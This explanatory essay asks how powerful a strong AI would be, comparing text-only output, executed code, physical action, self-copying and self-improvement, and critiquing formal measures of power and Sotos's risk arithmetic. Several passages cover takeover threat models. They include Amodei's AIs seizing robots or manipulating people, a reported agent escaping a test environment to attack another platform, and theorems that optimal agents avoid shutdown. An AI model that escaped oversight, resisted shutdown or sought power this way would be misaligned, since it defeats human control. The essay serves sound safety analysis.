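# How Powerful Would a Strong AI Be? Text Output, Physical Action, Self-Copying and Self-Improvement

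## The claim about strong AI and the terms it uses

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, such as proving theorems, writing software or planning a military campaign. Philosophers sometimes reserve the phrase for a machine with a conscious mind, but how powerful such a system would be does not depend on whether it is conscious. Some people expect strong AI to be the most powerful thing ever to exist. Others point out that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only produces text, which does nothing until somebody reads it and acts. Both views have some truth to them. Anyone can ignore a printed sentence or switch off the machine that printed it, but laws, military orders and computer programs are also text, and they cause a good deal of what happens in the world.

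Part of the trouble is that the dispute runs several claims together. There are at least four, and the evidence for each is different:

1. An AI that can only produce text for people to read is weak.
2. Physical action, self-copying and self-improvement would each add a great deal of power.
3. Together these additions would give one AI, or many AIs acting together, a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to prevail over all opponents combined.
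4. That would exceed every earlier power.

A sceptic who says that a chatbot can do little by itself and someone who says that strong AI could overpower humanity could both be right, because they are usually making different claims. The sceptic is asserting claim 1. The other person usually has in mind a system with robots, many copies and a long run of self-improvement, which is claim 3.

One of claims 3 and 4 can also be true without the other. A large modern army could defeat any army of the eighteenth century, but that does not mean it could defeat all the other armies of today. Similarly, a strong AI might outclass every power in history and still face rival AIs about as strong as itself.

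### Terms

Power here means the ability to bring about chosen outcomes, even if it is never used. Asteroids and epidemics don't have power in this sense, because they change a great deal without aiming at anything. Researchers have proposed formal measures of power, which need a separate discussion. An effector is anything through which a mind changes the world, such as a hand, a robot, a weapon, or a person who follows advice.

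A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work, so it is much more capable than strong AI. In the United States, however, the federal government now uses a similar term more broadly. President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that "Super Intelligence" is now the government's preferred term for AI of any kind. A federal paper on "Super Intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary software.

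A boxed AI is one whose only intended effect on the world is text that people read. The definition includes the word "intended" because a program that finds a flaw in its own computer may have effects that nobody planned.

An AI can be copied, unlike a person, because a trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Compute is the computing capacity needed to train or run a model. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, whereas a second copy of a model takes a file transfer and some spare compute. Self-copying means an AI setting up a running copy of itself on another computer, so the term doesn't apply when a company starts a thousand copies of its own model. Self-improvement means AI doing the research that makes the next AI more capable,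 whether or not a program rewrites its own code.

The three additions in claim 2 have different effects. Physical action gives an AI new ways to act on the world but doesn't make it more intelligent. Copying puts more minds to work and makes the AI harder to switch off. Self-improvement makes the AI more intelligent but doesn't directly give it physical abilities. The additions also have prerequisites. For example, an AI can copy itself only if it can run commands on another machine or get a person to run them, so an AI whose text reaches nobody can't copy itself, however intelligent it is.

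### Five levels of access

How much an AI can do depends on both its intelligence and where its output goes. Five levels cover the range of possibilities.

| Level of access | Where the output goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed off | To nobody | A model on a disconnected computer whose output no one reads |
| Text to a few readers | To a handful of people | A mathematician working through a proof with a model |
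| Text to the public | To anyone who asks | A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users |
| Text that computers execute | To software that carries it out | An agent that writes a program and runs it |
| Control of machines that move matter | To motors, pumps and vehicles | Laboratory equipment that a model operates |

Text can move up these levels without any change to the AI. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is widely considered the hardest problem in mathematics. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported that Alpöge guided the model through the proof and then wrote about it on a personal website, which opened to everybody an argument that had reached only one reader. Text moves up further when somebody pastes code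 written by a chatbot into a computer and runs it, though a person has at least had the chance to look at it first.

The largest jump on the list is to text that computers execute. Suppose a model writes a command that deletes a file. On a chat screen, that command is advice to the reader. In an agent, the model still only produces text, but a small program scans the text for commands and passes them to the operating system. The program then returns the results to the model as new text, and the model writes the next command. The file is deleted without a person deciding anything after the task begins.

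An AI that "only produces text" can still affect the world, since the same description fits an agent with a bank account. Commands can send messages, move money, order materials and hire people. Many machines that move matter also take instructions from computers, and if such a machine is already online, it may take few further steps to get from executed text to physical action.

### From Good's machine to tools and agents

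The claim is older than any of these systems. The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also guessed that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's models.

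The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish how fast the machine would improve. Each round of design might take a week or thirty years, depending on how much experiment and compute it needs. The reasoning also concerns only intelligence, so a further argument is needed to show how much power that intelligence would bring. Good's best-known line is that this machine would be the last invention humanity needs to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the line often drop that condition, though a Gizmodo article includes it. The condition relies on the machine explaining to people how to control it, which it could do through text.

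Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) studied an Oracle AI, one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". It analysed several ways of controlling such an AI and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remained potentially dangerous. An oracle is close to a boxed AI, so this conclusion counts somewhat against the idea that text alone is harmless. However, the conclusion rests on analysis, because nobody in 2012 had a strong AI to test.

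In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a different distinction, between a tool and an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, he objected that its staff had neglected this distinction. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

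Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data available. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of the action and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can build either one. Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the usual picture of an oracle, which he took to be an agent with its own goals that people had trapped in a box. His tool has no goals, so there is no agent to confine and no reason to expect it to trick people.

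Some people objected that self-improvement would turn any such system into an agent. Karnofsky disagreed because he thought people could put a tool into a loop that improved it, set the loop to stop after a fixed number of rounds, and end up with a better tool. If that is right, self-improvement does not require an AI that acts freely in the world, since people can run the loop. Others argued that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun their competitors. He answered that this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

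Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents has held up better than his forecast. He argued that the tool ought to be the default picture of advanced AI, since practically all software then could run as one. Developers have since routinely connected their best models to systems that execute the output. But the distinction still identifies the point at which calculation becomes action. It also fits the levels of access well, since a tool's output goes to readers and an agent's goes to something that executes it. The line blurs when a person follows a tool's output without thinking, as a driver might follow every turn on a map, because that person then acts as an effector for the software. Claim 1 depends largely on how often people would do this for a strong AI.

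### The claim today

Prominent people in the field have usually made narrower claims than the slogan about the most powerful thing ever. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that ChatGPT is, in an important sense, "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". He reasoned that hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day, so a small new ability or a small fault has a very large total effect. This is a good reason to doubt that text is weak, but a poorer reason to call ChatGPT powerful in the sense of bringing about chosen outcomes, since its effects are the sum of a great many separate conversations in which users mostly pursue their own purposes. Altman also compares ChatGPT with individual people, who are much less powerful than states and armies.

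Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a claim closer to the slogan in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The copies could cooperate, and each would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, by military means or through influence and control. He thought the best counterargument was that the AIs would lack bodies, but he rejected it because they could take over existing robots, build new ones, or pay and manipulate people.

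Amodei's AI has no body, but it has internet access and every other interface a remote worker has, and it can run for weeks without supervision. He acknowledged that the response time of the physical world might slow it down. His claim is therefore a version of claim 3, about an AI with nearly everything enabled, and it doesn't support the idea that a boxed AI would be powerful.

Other heads of AI companies have recently made similar statements. Giella reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These statements show how seriously the people building AI take claim 3, but they are weak evidence that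 it is true. Wang's remark, as quoted, doesn't explain how people would lose control. Both statements are also about superintelligence, and a strong AI that only matched people might be much easier to live with.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) made the underlying point more carefully, writing that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world and citing Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider as evidence. He also gave reasons for caution. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A lone human without education or equipment would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, such as countries and companies. Carlsmith replied that AIs could also form groups and build technology, and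 that the work that confers power today is largely intellectual, including research, engineering, strategy and persuasion.

Carlsmith's essay also shows why it helps to consider a strong AI's abilities separately from its motives. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised the figure to above 10% in a note of May 2022. These figures combine what AI systems could do with whether people would build and deploy them and whether the systems would seek power, so they can't be used as estimates of ability alone. Someone could give a low figure and still believe that strong AI would be overwhelmingly powerful, but very well behaved. Amodei makes the same separation when he treats "if it chose to" as the key question and discusses it at length. The question of what a strong AI could do is narrower, and it can be answered, or at least narrowed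 further, without knowing what the AI would want.

Today's leading AI systems are not confined to a box. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went in four years from hardly being able to write a sensible line of code to doing most of the coding at the leading AI developers. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an agent running on OpenAI models had got out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked another company's platform. The boxed AI is now mostly a thought experiment, which limits an AI to writing text for human readers and asks how much more it could do if it were more intelligent. Researchers have tried to act this out in role-played games between an "AI" and its keeper. The opposite thought experiment holds intelligence fixed and adds access one step at a time. Observations of real agents rarely allow either comparison, because a system's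 intelligence and access usually increase in the same year.

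## What power is and how it can be measured

"The most powerful thing ever to exist" could mean the thing with the largest effect, the thing with the widest control over outcomes, or the thing that would win a conflict with everything else. People who use the phrase rarely say which they mean, even though a claim may be true in only some of these senses.

If power is measured by the size of an effect, an asteroid can be powerful. The one that struck Earth 66 million years ago probably did more than any empire to determine which animals are alive today. A nuclear arsenal is a fairer comparison for a strong AI, since people built it and can decide whether to use it. But an arsenal gives its owners few outcomes to choose from. A government can use a warhead to destroy a city, or threaten to, but not to cure a disease or balance a budget.

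States are much better at control. They collect taxes, build roads and run courts, and so shape millions of lives in fairly specific ways. Humanity as a whole controls more than any single state. Carlsmith describes human control over the environment as unprecedented in its scale and sophistication, but people have this power collectively, and no one can direct all of it. So it makes sense to compare a single AI with the strongest state, and all AIs together with humanity.

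A "decisive advantage" in a conflict is likewise an advantage over humanity as a whole, including its armies, its factories and any other AIs on its side.

An AI could also be powerful in one of these senses and not in another. An AI that ran the power grids, warehouses and payrolls of a continent might control more than any state ever has, and still lose a conflict to a technician who could cut off its electricity. An AI that could release a lethal virus, and do nothing else, might defeat humanity but have little control over what happened afterwards. Carlsmith draws a related contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An opponent that plans around every attempt to stop it is a different kind of problem, even if it has done less damage so far.

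### The best achievable value over many goals

Carlsmith informally defines power as the kind of thing that is useful to many different agents with many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned much the same idea into a formula. They imagined an agent in a world with a finite number of states, which moves from state to state by acting. A goal is a list of rewards, one number for each state. The agent has a lot of power in a state if, starting from there, it could do well at most of the goals it might have:

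POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s, R) − R(s) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the state the agent is in now.
- R is one possible goal, and R(s) is the reward it assigns to state s.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. A reward that arrives one step later is worth γ times as much.
- V(s, R) is the highest total reward the agent could collect from s onward if it acted perfectly.
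- E means the average over many goals, which the user of the formula draws from some chosen distribution.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The fraction at the front turns the total reward, which could grow very large, into something like an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay where it is, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can either stay put or move to a second state and remain there will pick the better of the two, which raises its power to 2/3. With a hundred such states within one step, its power is about 0.99. Each extra option increases the agent's power, but by less than the one before.

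The result depends on the choice of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compared states across many distributions. They proved that a state has at least as much power as another under most distributions if its options include a copy of the other's options, plus some more. They also proved that in many environments of this kind, the best long-run strategy for most goals avoids shutdown.

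These theorems are about optimal agents in fully visible worlds with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues write that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. In one of their examples, the option with more power (3/4 against 2/3) is the better choice for only a third of goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found more generally that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options without some information about the agent's goals. For example, whether a port or a laboratory gives its owner more power may depend on what the owner wants. Tarsney adds that the idea that agents pursue power by default predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If so, a "decisive advantage" may be easier to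 define than being somewhat more powerful than a particular country.

A high score also doesn't mean that an agent will use its power or try to get more. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

### Influence in bits

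Another measure, empowerment, does without goals altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. They treated the world as something like a telephone line, with the agent's actions going in at one end and the later state of the world coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that line. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write it in this form:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

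Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent can later perceive of the world. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is the average number of bits somebody would learn about A by seeing S. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. "Max" means that the calculation uses whichever way of choosing actions makes I(A; S) largest. Like power in general, empowerment concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does it.

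When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent in a maze can step in four directions or stand still, which gives it 3,125 possible sequences of moves over five steps. On an open floor, these sequences lead to only 61 squares, so the agent's empowerment is a little under 6 bits. In a dead-end corridor, they lead to 6 squares, or about 2.6 bits.

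The same calculation works for an AI that only produces text. Suppose the AI must send one of four messages to a single reader, and each message is a request for a different outcome. If the reader ignores every request, the AI has 0 bits of empowerment, because the outcome is the same whichever message it sends. If the reader always carries out the request, the AI has 2 bits, since log₂ 4 = 2.

Now suppose the reader obeys half the time, at random, and otherwise does nothing. An observer who sees one of the four outcomes can tell which message the AI sent, and so learns 2 bits. If nothing happens, the observer learns 0 bits, so the average is 1 bit.

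The AI is equally intelligent in all three cases, and only the reader differs. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment.

Intelligence still matters. The formula uses the best possible way of choosing actions, so a dim AI and a brilliant one get the same score if they have the same four messages to send. Real agents fall short of this maximum, some by more than others. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated a version based on the actions that an agent really takes. Without the instruction to reason step by step, agents made much worse use of the same available moves. Their scores fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in a simple grid game, and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on rods.

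Song and colleagues also tested agents on a copy of a shopping site's administration pages, where the agent had to find a username and password and log in. An agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored slightly below zero, which is an artefact of the estimation method. So the measure can detect when an agent gains access without anyone specifying in advance which moments to look for.

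Song and colleagues note that their measure does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. That is a serious gap here, because a boxed AI is supposed to have only this kind of influence.

### Two bits over a lamp

The main defect of empowerment as a measure is that it does not depend on what the outcomes are. An AI that can set a lamp to any of four brightness levels has 2 bits of empowerment, the same as an AI that can send a missile to any of four cities.

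*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that maximising a person's empowerment can lead to absurd choices. In its example, a robot assistant can give a person, for three steps, either a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with anything the person wants, or real help with which the person can achieve any of four goals. The board scores 9 bits, because the person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each step, and eight options give 3 bits per step. The real help scores only about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless board.

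Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham. For each goal on a list, this measure takes the probability that the person would achieve it if they pursued it, then combines these probabilities into one score. The useless board gets the worst possible score on this measure. The two measures also disagree in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by each measure. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical order.

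This solves the problem of the switches but not that of the missile. Heitzig and Potham deliberately treat all the goals on their list alike, so four lamp settings and four target cities would still get equal scores if both were on the list. Turner and colleagues' formula also gives equal scores, unless the chosen goals attach more reward to what happens to cities than to lamps. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) leaves a similar choice open, since its formula includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. Any numerical measure of power seems to require somebody's judgement about which outcomes matter.

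### The set of reachable states

Engineers who design autopilots and thermostats use a simpler idea, the set of states that a controller can bring about through its control signals. The blogger billjackson7, in *Interface-bound agents #2*, applied this to AI. The post splits an agent into sensors, an input channel, processing of any power whatsoever, an output channel, and actuators, which are the parts that turn signals into physical effects. In the simplest version, the world changes according to

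x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where x(t) is the state of the world at time t, A describes how the world changes when left alone, u(t) is the signal that the agent sends, and B describes what the actuators do with that signal. An agent with a better mind can choose better signals, but B stays the same until something changes the actuators. The reachable set contains every state that some sequence of signals would produce. Intelligence therefore doesn't enlarge it, but a more intelligent agent can find routes to states that another agent would never manage to reach. (An agent might also use its existing access to obtain more, which would change B.)

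billjackson7, in *Interface bound agents #3*, adds a limit on speed. Imagine a robot that has to arrange ten objects on an eight-by-eight grid. Specifying the arrangement takes about 60 bits, so a robot that can send only one bit per second needs about a minute. If vibration shakes the objects out of place within ten seconds, the robot will never finish, no matter how intelligent it is.

The blogger calls the work exploratory, admits to being new to control theory, and expects some of the mathematical details to be wrong. The robot example seems sound, but it applies best to tasks that need constant correction. A message of very few bits can start a factory or a war, with other people and machines doing the rest of the work.

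The table compares the measures using the example of the four messages. For Turner and colleagues' measure, it assumes that every outcome, including "nothing happens", is permanent and has a random value between 0 and 1.

| Reader | Empowerment | Turner and colleagues' POWER | Requested outcomes within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every message | 0 bits | 0.50 | None |
| Obeys half the time | 1 bit | 0.65 | Four, none of them certain |
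| Always obeys | 2 bits | 0.80 | Four |

All three measures put the readers in the same order. None of them indicates whether the AI could beat anyone.

### Power as taking from others

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models a "jungle" economy, in which each agent has a strength and can take all the resources of anyone weaker. In this model, an AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources ends up with everything.

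The proof is trivial, as Gans says, and the result depends mostly on the assumptions. In the model, agents lose nothing by using power, and they can't form coalitions. The AI therefore only has to be stronger than the strongest individual, but in practice it would face governments, armies and alliances. Leaving out coalitions is a large omission, because coalitions of weaker opponents have often defeated stronger powers.

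Gans then assumes that the AI has to use resources to gain strength. It starts with no strength, takes resources from the weakest people first, and uses them to become strong enough to take from the next weakest. It eventually takes everything if each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses up. Anyone who expects an AI to gain a decisive advantage has to believe that this condition holds. If overcoming the last few opponents requires a lot of resources, the AI may stop before it has taken everything.

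The paper's more surprising result is that an AI might choose not to gain power at all. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can improve only by building other, specialised AIs. An AI that specialised in gaining power would become stronger than the paperclip AI and keep all the resources for itself, so the paperclip AI would not build one. The argument depends on the new AI having different goals from the AI that built it. It would fail if an AI could improve itself directly or reliably pass on its own goals.

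*Summary of the sequence*, a forum post about experiments that extended Turner and colleagues' measure of power to several agents, reports that agents with unrelated goals tended to compete unless the experimenters aligned those goals. This suggests that agents may come into conflict without hostility, simply because they have different plans for the same resources, though the experiments used simple simulated environments.

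### What would count as evidence

With these distinctions, we can say in advance what would support or count against each of the four claims about strong AI.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI that can only produce text for people to read is weak | Readers ignore or check most advice, and text from more capable models changes their actions no more than text from weaker ones | Readers often take costly or irreversible steps because of a model's text, and do so more as models improve |
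| 2. Physical action, self-copying and self-improvement would each add a great deal of power | The same model achieves far more with one of these than without it | Agents stall at slow physical steps, people easily find and remove copies, or each round of AI research yields less than the last |
| 3. Together they would give a decisive advantage | AIs defeat defenders who cooperate and have good AIs of their own, or one developer's lead keeps growing | Rivals catch up within months, or defenders with slightly weaker AIs hold out |
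| 4. That would exceed every earlier power | AIs bring about outcomes of many kinds that no state could, without depending on people for chips and electricity | Important tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome |

The last entry matters because people often assume that such limits are far away. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, questions the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, since even a mind with unlimited memory and computing capacity would have to obey physical laws. The essay grants that there may be "ample headroom" above humans, and a limit well above human level would offer little reassurance.

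The best evidence for claims 1 and 2 would come from tests that change one thing at a time, such as comparing the same model with and without tools, or two models of different ability writing to the same readers. A strong AI could presumably do anything a present-day system can do, but whether it would also share that system's failures depends on their cause. A failure caused by poor reasoning may disappear with the next model, but one caused by a reader who refuses to cooperate, or by a chemical reaction that takes three weeks, is more likely to persist.

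Claim 3 is harder to test, since nobody can stage a conflict between an AI and the rest of the world. Smaller contests, such as attacks on a defended computer network, can show whether attackers or defenders gain more from better AI. But they leave out some of the defenses humanity would have, such as the armed forces of many countries, which a company defending its network usually can't call on.

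## The argument that intelligence is weak without hands

An intelligence that can neither communicate nor move anything can't hurt anybody, however clever or malicious it is. Sotos (2021) starts from this point in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* and concludes that superintelligence is at most a secondary concern. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, compares the isolated AI to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but can hardly move or speak.

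He divides any dangerous system into a central system, which decides, and peripheral systems, or effectors, which act. He argues that the danger lies in the effectors. Snakes have tiny brains, yet they bite about five million people a year and kill about 100,000 of them. Stalin was not superintelligent either, but he directed a security apparatus that killed a million people in 1937 and 1938, which he could not have done with the same brain in Switzerland.

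The comparison shows that a mind needs an apparatus, but not that it has to start with one. Stalin had to win control of the Soviet state, and he did so largely by talking, writing and making appointments. Lenin was living in Switzerland at the start of 1917, travelled back to Russia by train, and headed its government by the end of the year. A Stalin in Switzerland would be harmless only if he couldn't leave and nobody outside would talk to him.

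Sotos might well agree, because he counts words as an effector. He notes that Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense* helped start the American Revolution. By his reasoning, only a sealed-off AI is harmless. A boxed AI has readers, so it is as dangerous as what it can get them to do. His argument therefore doesn't support claim 1, that an AI which only produces text for people to read is weak, unless there is evidence that words have little effect.

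He next argues that people already control the most dangerous effectors. Nuclear weapons are one example, but he thinks biotechnology is worse because it needs no heavy industry and far more people could learn to misuse it. People can also get help from what he calls savants, programs that far outperform humans in one or a few areas, such as pocket calculators and software that predicts the shapes of proteins. A malicious person with a savant could use an existing weapon in much the same way as a superintelligence could, and probably sooner. A new superintelligence would therefore add one more actor to those who can already end civilisation.

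A single system could become good at many fields at once, and general language models have developed more or less in that way. This weakens Sotos's argument that savants for biology must come before superintelligence because a superintelligence, by definition, excels in nearly every field, including biology.

He also argues that physical limits would give people time to respond. Suppose a machine became superintelligent within minutes and immediately devised a perfect plan, but the plan needed radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world. Making and installing them would take a long time, leaving a "vulnerability window" in which people could still stop it. This seems right for any plan that needs goods nobody has made yet, and it is a good reason to keep dangerous equipment scarce. However, the delay only helps if people notice the plan, and manufacturers fill many orders without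 asking what the goods are for. A patient AI might also do nothing suspicious until everything was in place. If the plan used existing weapons or computer networks, there might be hardly any delay.

### The formula for one more actor

Sotos quantifies the extra risk with a formula from an earlier paper, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017). Sotos derived the formula while trying to explain why astronomers have found no signals from other civilisations.

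Suppose that N actors can each end civilisation, and that each has probability P of doing so in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(N × y)

The median lifetime is the value of y that makes this chance one half:

Median lifetime = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.69 / (N × P)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the shorter version on the right is accurate when P is small.

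Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. Civilisation's median lifetime is then 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same yearly chance shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years and the superintelligence shortens it by less than 7 hours. The loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of actors, because each newcomer adds a smaller share of the total risk and the median lifetime is already shorter.

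The arithmetic is correct, but these tiny losses depend on assuming that the superintelligence has the same P as a biologist. Sotos also tries larger values. An AI with a hundred times a biologist's P is equivalent to adding a hundred biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event", although it would shorten the median lifetime by about seven years. He also considers an AI with P = 0.05, a one-in-twenty chance each year. With 3,000 biologists, that raises the total yearly risk from 0.3% to a little over 5% and reduces the median lifetime from 231 years to about 13.

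He draws a different conclusion from the same figure. An AI with P = 0.05 is equivalent to 50,000 more biologists, and he thinks the world will probably have 50,000 people with this ability before it has software that wants to kill everyone. The table shows how much the result depends on the number of people, again with a one-in-a-million chance per year for each person. The last row uses his estimate of 180,000, roughly the number of scientists who published five or more papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

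| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime without the AI | Loss from an AI with the same P as a person | Median lifetime with an AI at P = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | About 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | Under 7 hours | About 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.8 years | About 11 minutes | About 3 years |

Even in the last row, the more dangerous AI removes about a fifth of the time that civilisation has left.

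Sotos gives another example, with human actors, in which one outweighs all the rest. He considers the possibility that the main obstacle to ending civilisation is money rather than knowledge, and that a billion dollars would be enough. He counts 2,755 people and families with that much. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, civilisation's median lifetime would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% chance instead, it would be 4.2 years. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a new actor is unimportant just because there are already many others.

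A related argument is that risk has a ceiling. If people already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most 1 percentage point. But 3,000 biologists, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, would together have only about a 6% chance over 20 years. Adding the AI with P = 0.05 would raise that to about 66%.

### How dangerous people already are

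The conclusion therefore holds only if human beings are already extremely dangerous. Sotos admits that his estimates here are speculative. If 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance of it surviving from August 2021, when he wrote, to December 2026 would be a little under 40%. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against that estimate.

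*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports 46 experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median was 0.3%. The 3,000 biologists in the example also produce a yearly risk of 0.3%, but that is the risk of ending civilisation. Covid killed millions without ending civilisation, so the experts presumably thought a collapse much less likely than 0.3%. If human beings are only a tenth as dangerous as in the example, civilisation's median lifetime is about 2,300 years without the AI, but still about 13 years with the AI at P = 0.05.

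Surveys that compare the dangers give mixed support. The 5% that Sotos uses for AI comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate for the chance of human extinction was 5% from superintelligent AI, 2% from the worst engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear war. For at least a billion deaths, though, AI was lowest at 5%, compared with 10% for each of the others. Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to treat the results with caution.

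Their 5% also covers 92 years, while Sotos deliberately applies it to each year. Spread over the whole period, it is about 0.06% a year. Even that rate would cut the median lifetime in the first example from 231 years to about 195, a much bigger loss than 28 days.

A later forecasting exercise counts more clearly against his ranking. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, both experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) thought biological threats were less likely to cause catastrophe or extinction than AI or nuclear weapons. These are opinions about events that have never happened, so they can't settle the matter, but they don't support the idea that the risk from people is already so high that AI could add little to it.

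### Actors who help each other

The formula also assumes that actors are independent, so a newcomer doesn't change anyone else's N or P. An AI that people can consult would probably change both. Amodei argues that people with the skill to cause mass death usually have good careers and a lot to lose, while those who might want to do it usually lack the skill. An AI that helped anyone who asked would make that skill available to the second group. It could make the existing list of actors much longer even if it had no goal of harming people itself.

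The experts consulted by the Forecasting Research Institute expected an effect of this kind. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving, and OpenAI's o3 model turned out to have reached that level already. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary abilities. A fivefold increase in the risk from people would reduce the median lifetime in the first example from 231 years to 46.

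These are forecasts, not measurements, and a later laboratory trial produced contrary evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters before and after a trial in which AI gave novices no measurable help with laboratory tasks. The forecasters' median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also thought the risk would roughly double if AI made novices five times as successful in a later trial, so they expected skill to matter but not to be the only obstacle.

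Sotos accepts that software will make people more dangerous, which is one of his main reasons for worrying about biotechnology. He attributes this danger to savants and treats superintelligence as a separate, later problem. But o3 is a general language model, so the same line of development may lead both to more dangerous people and to strong AI.

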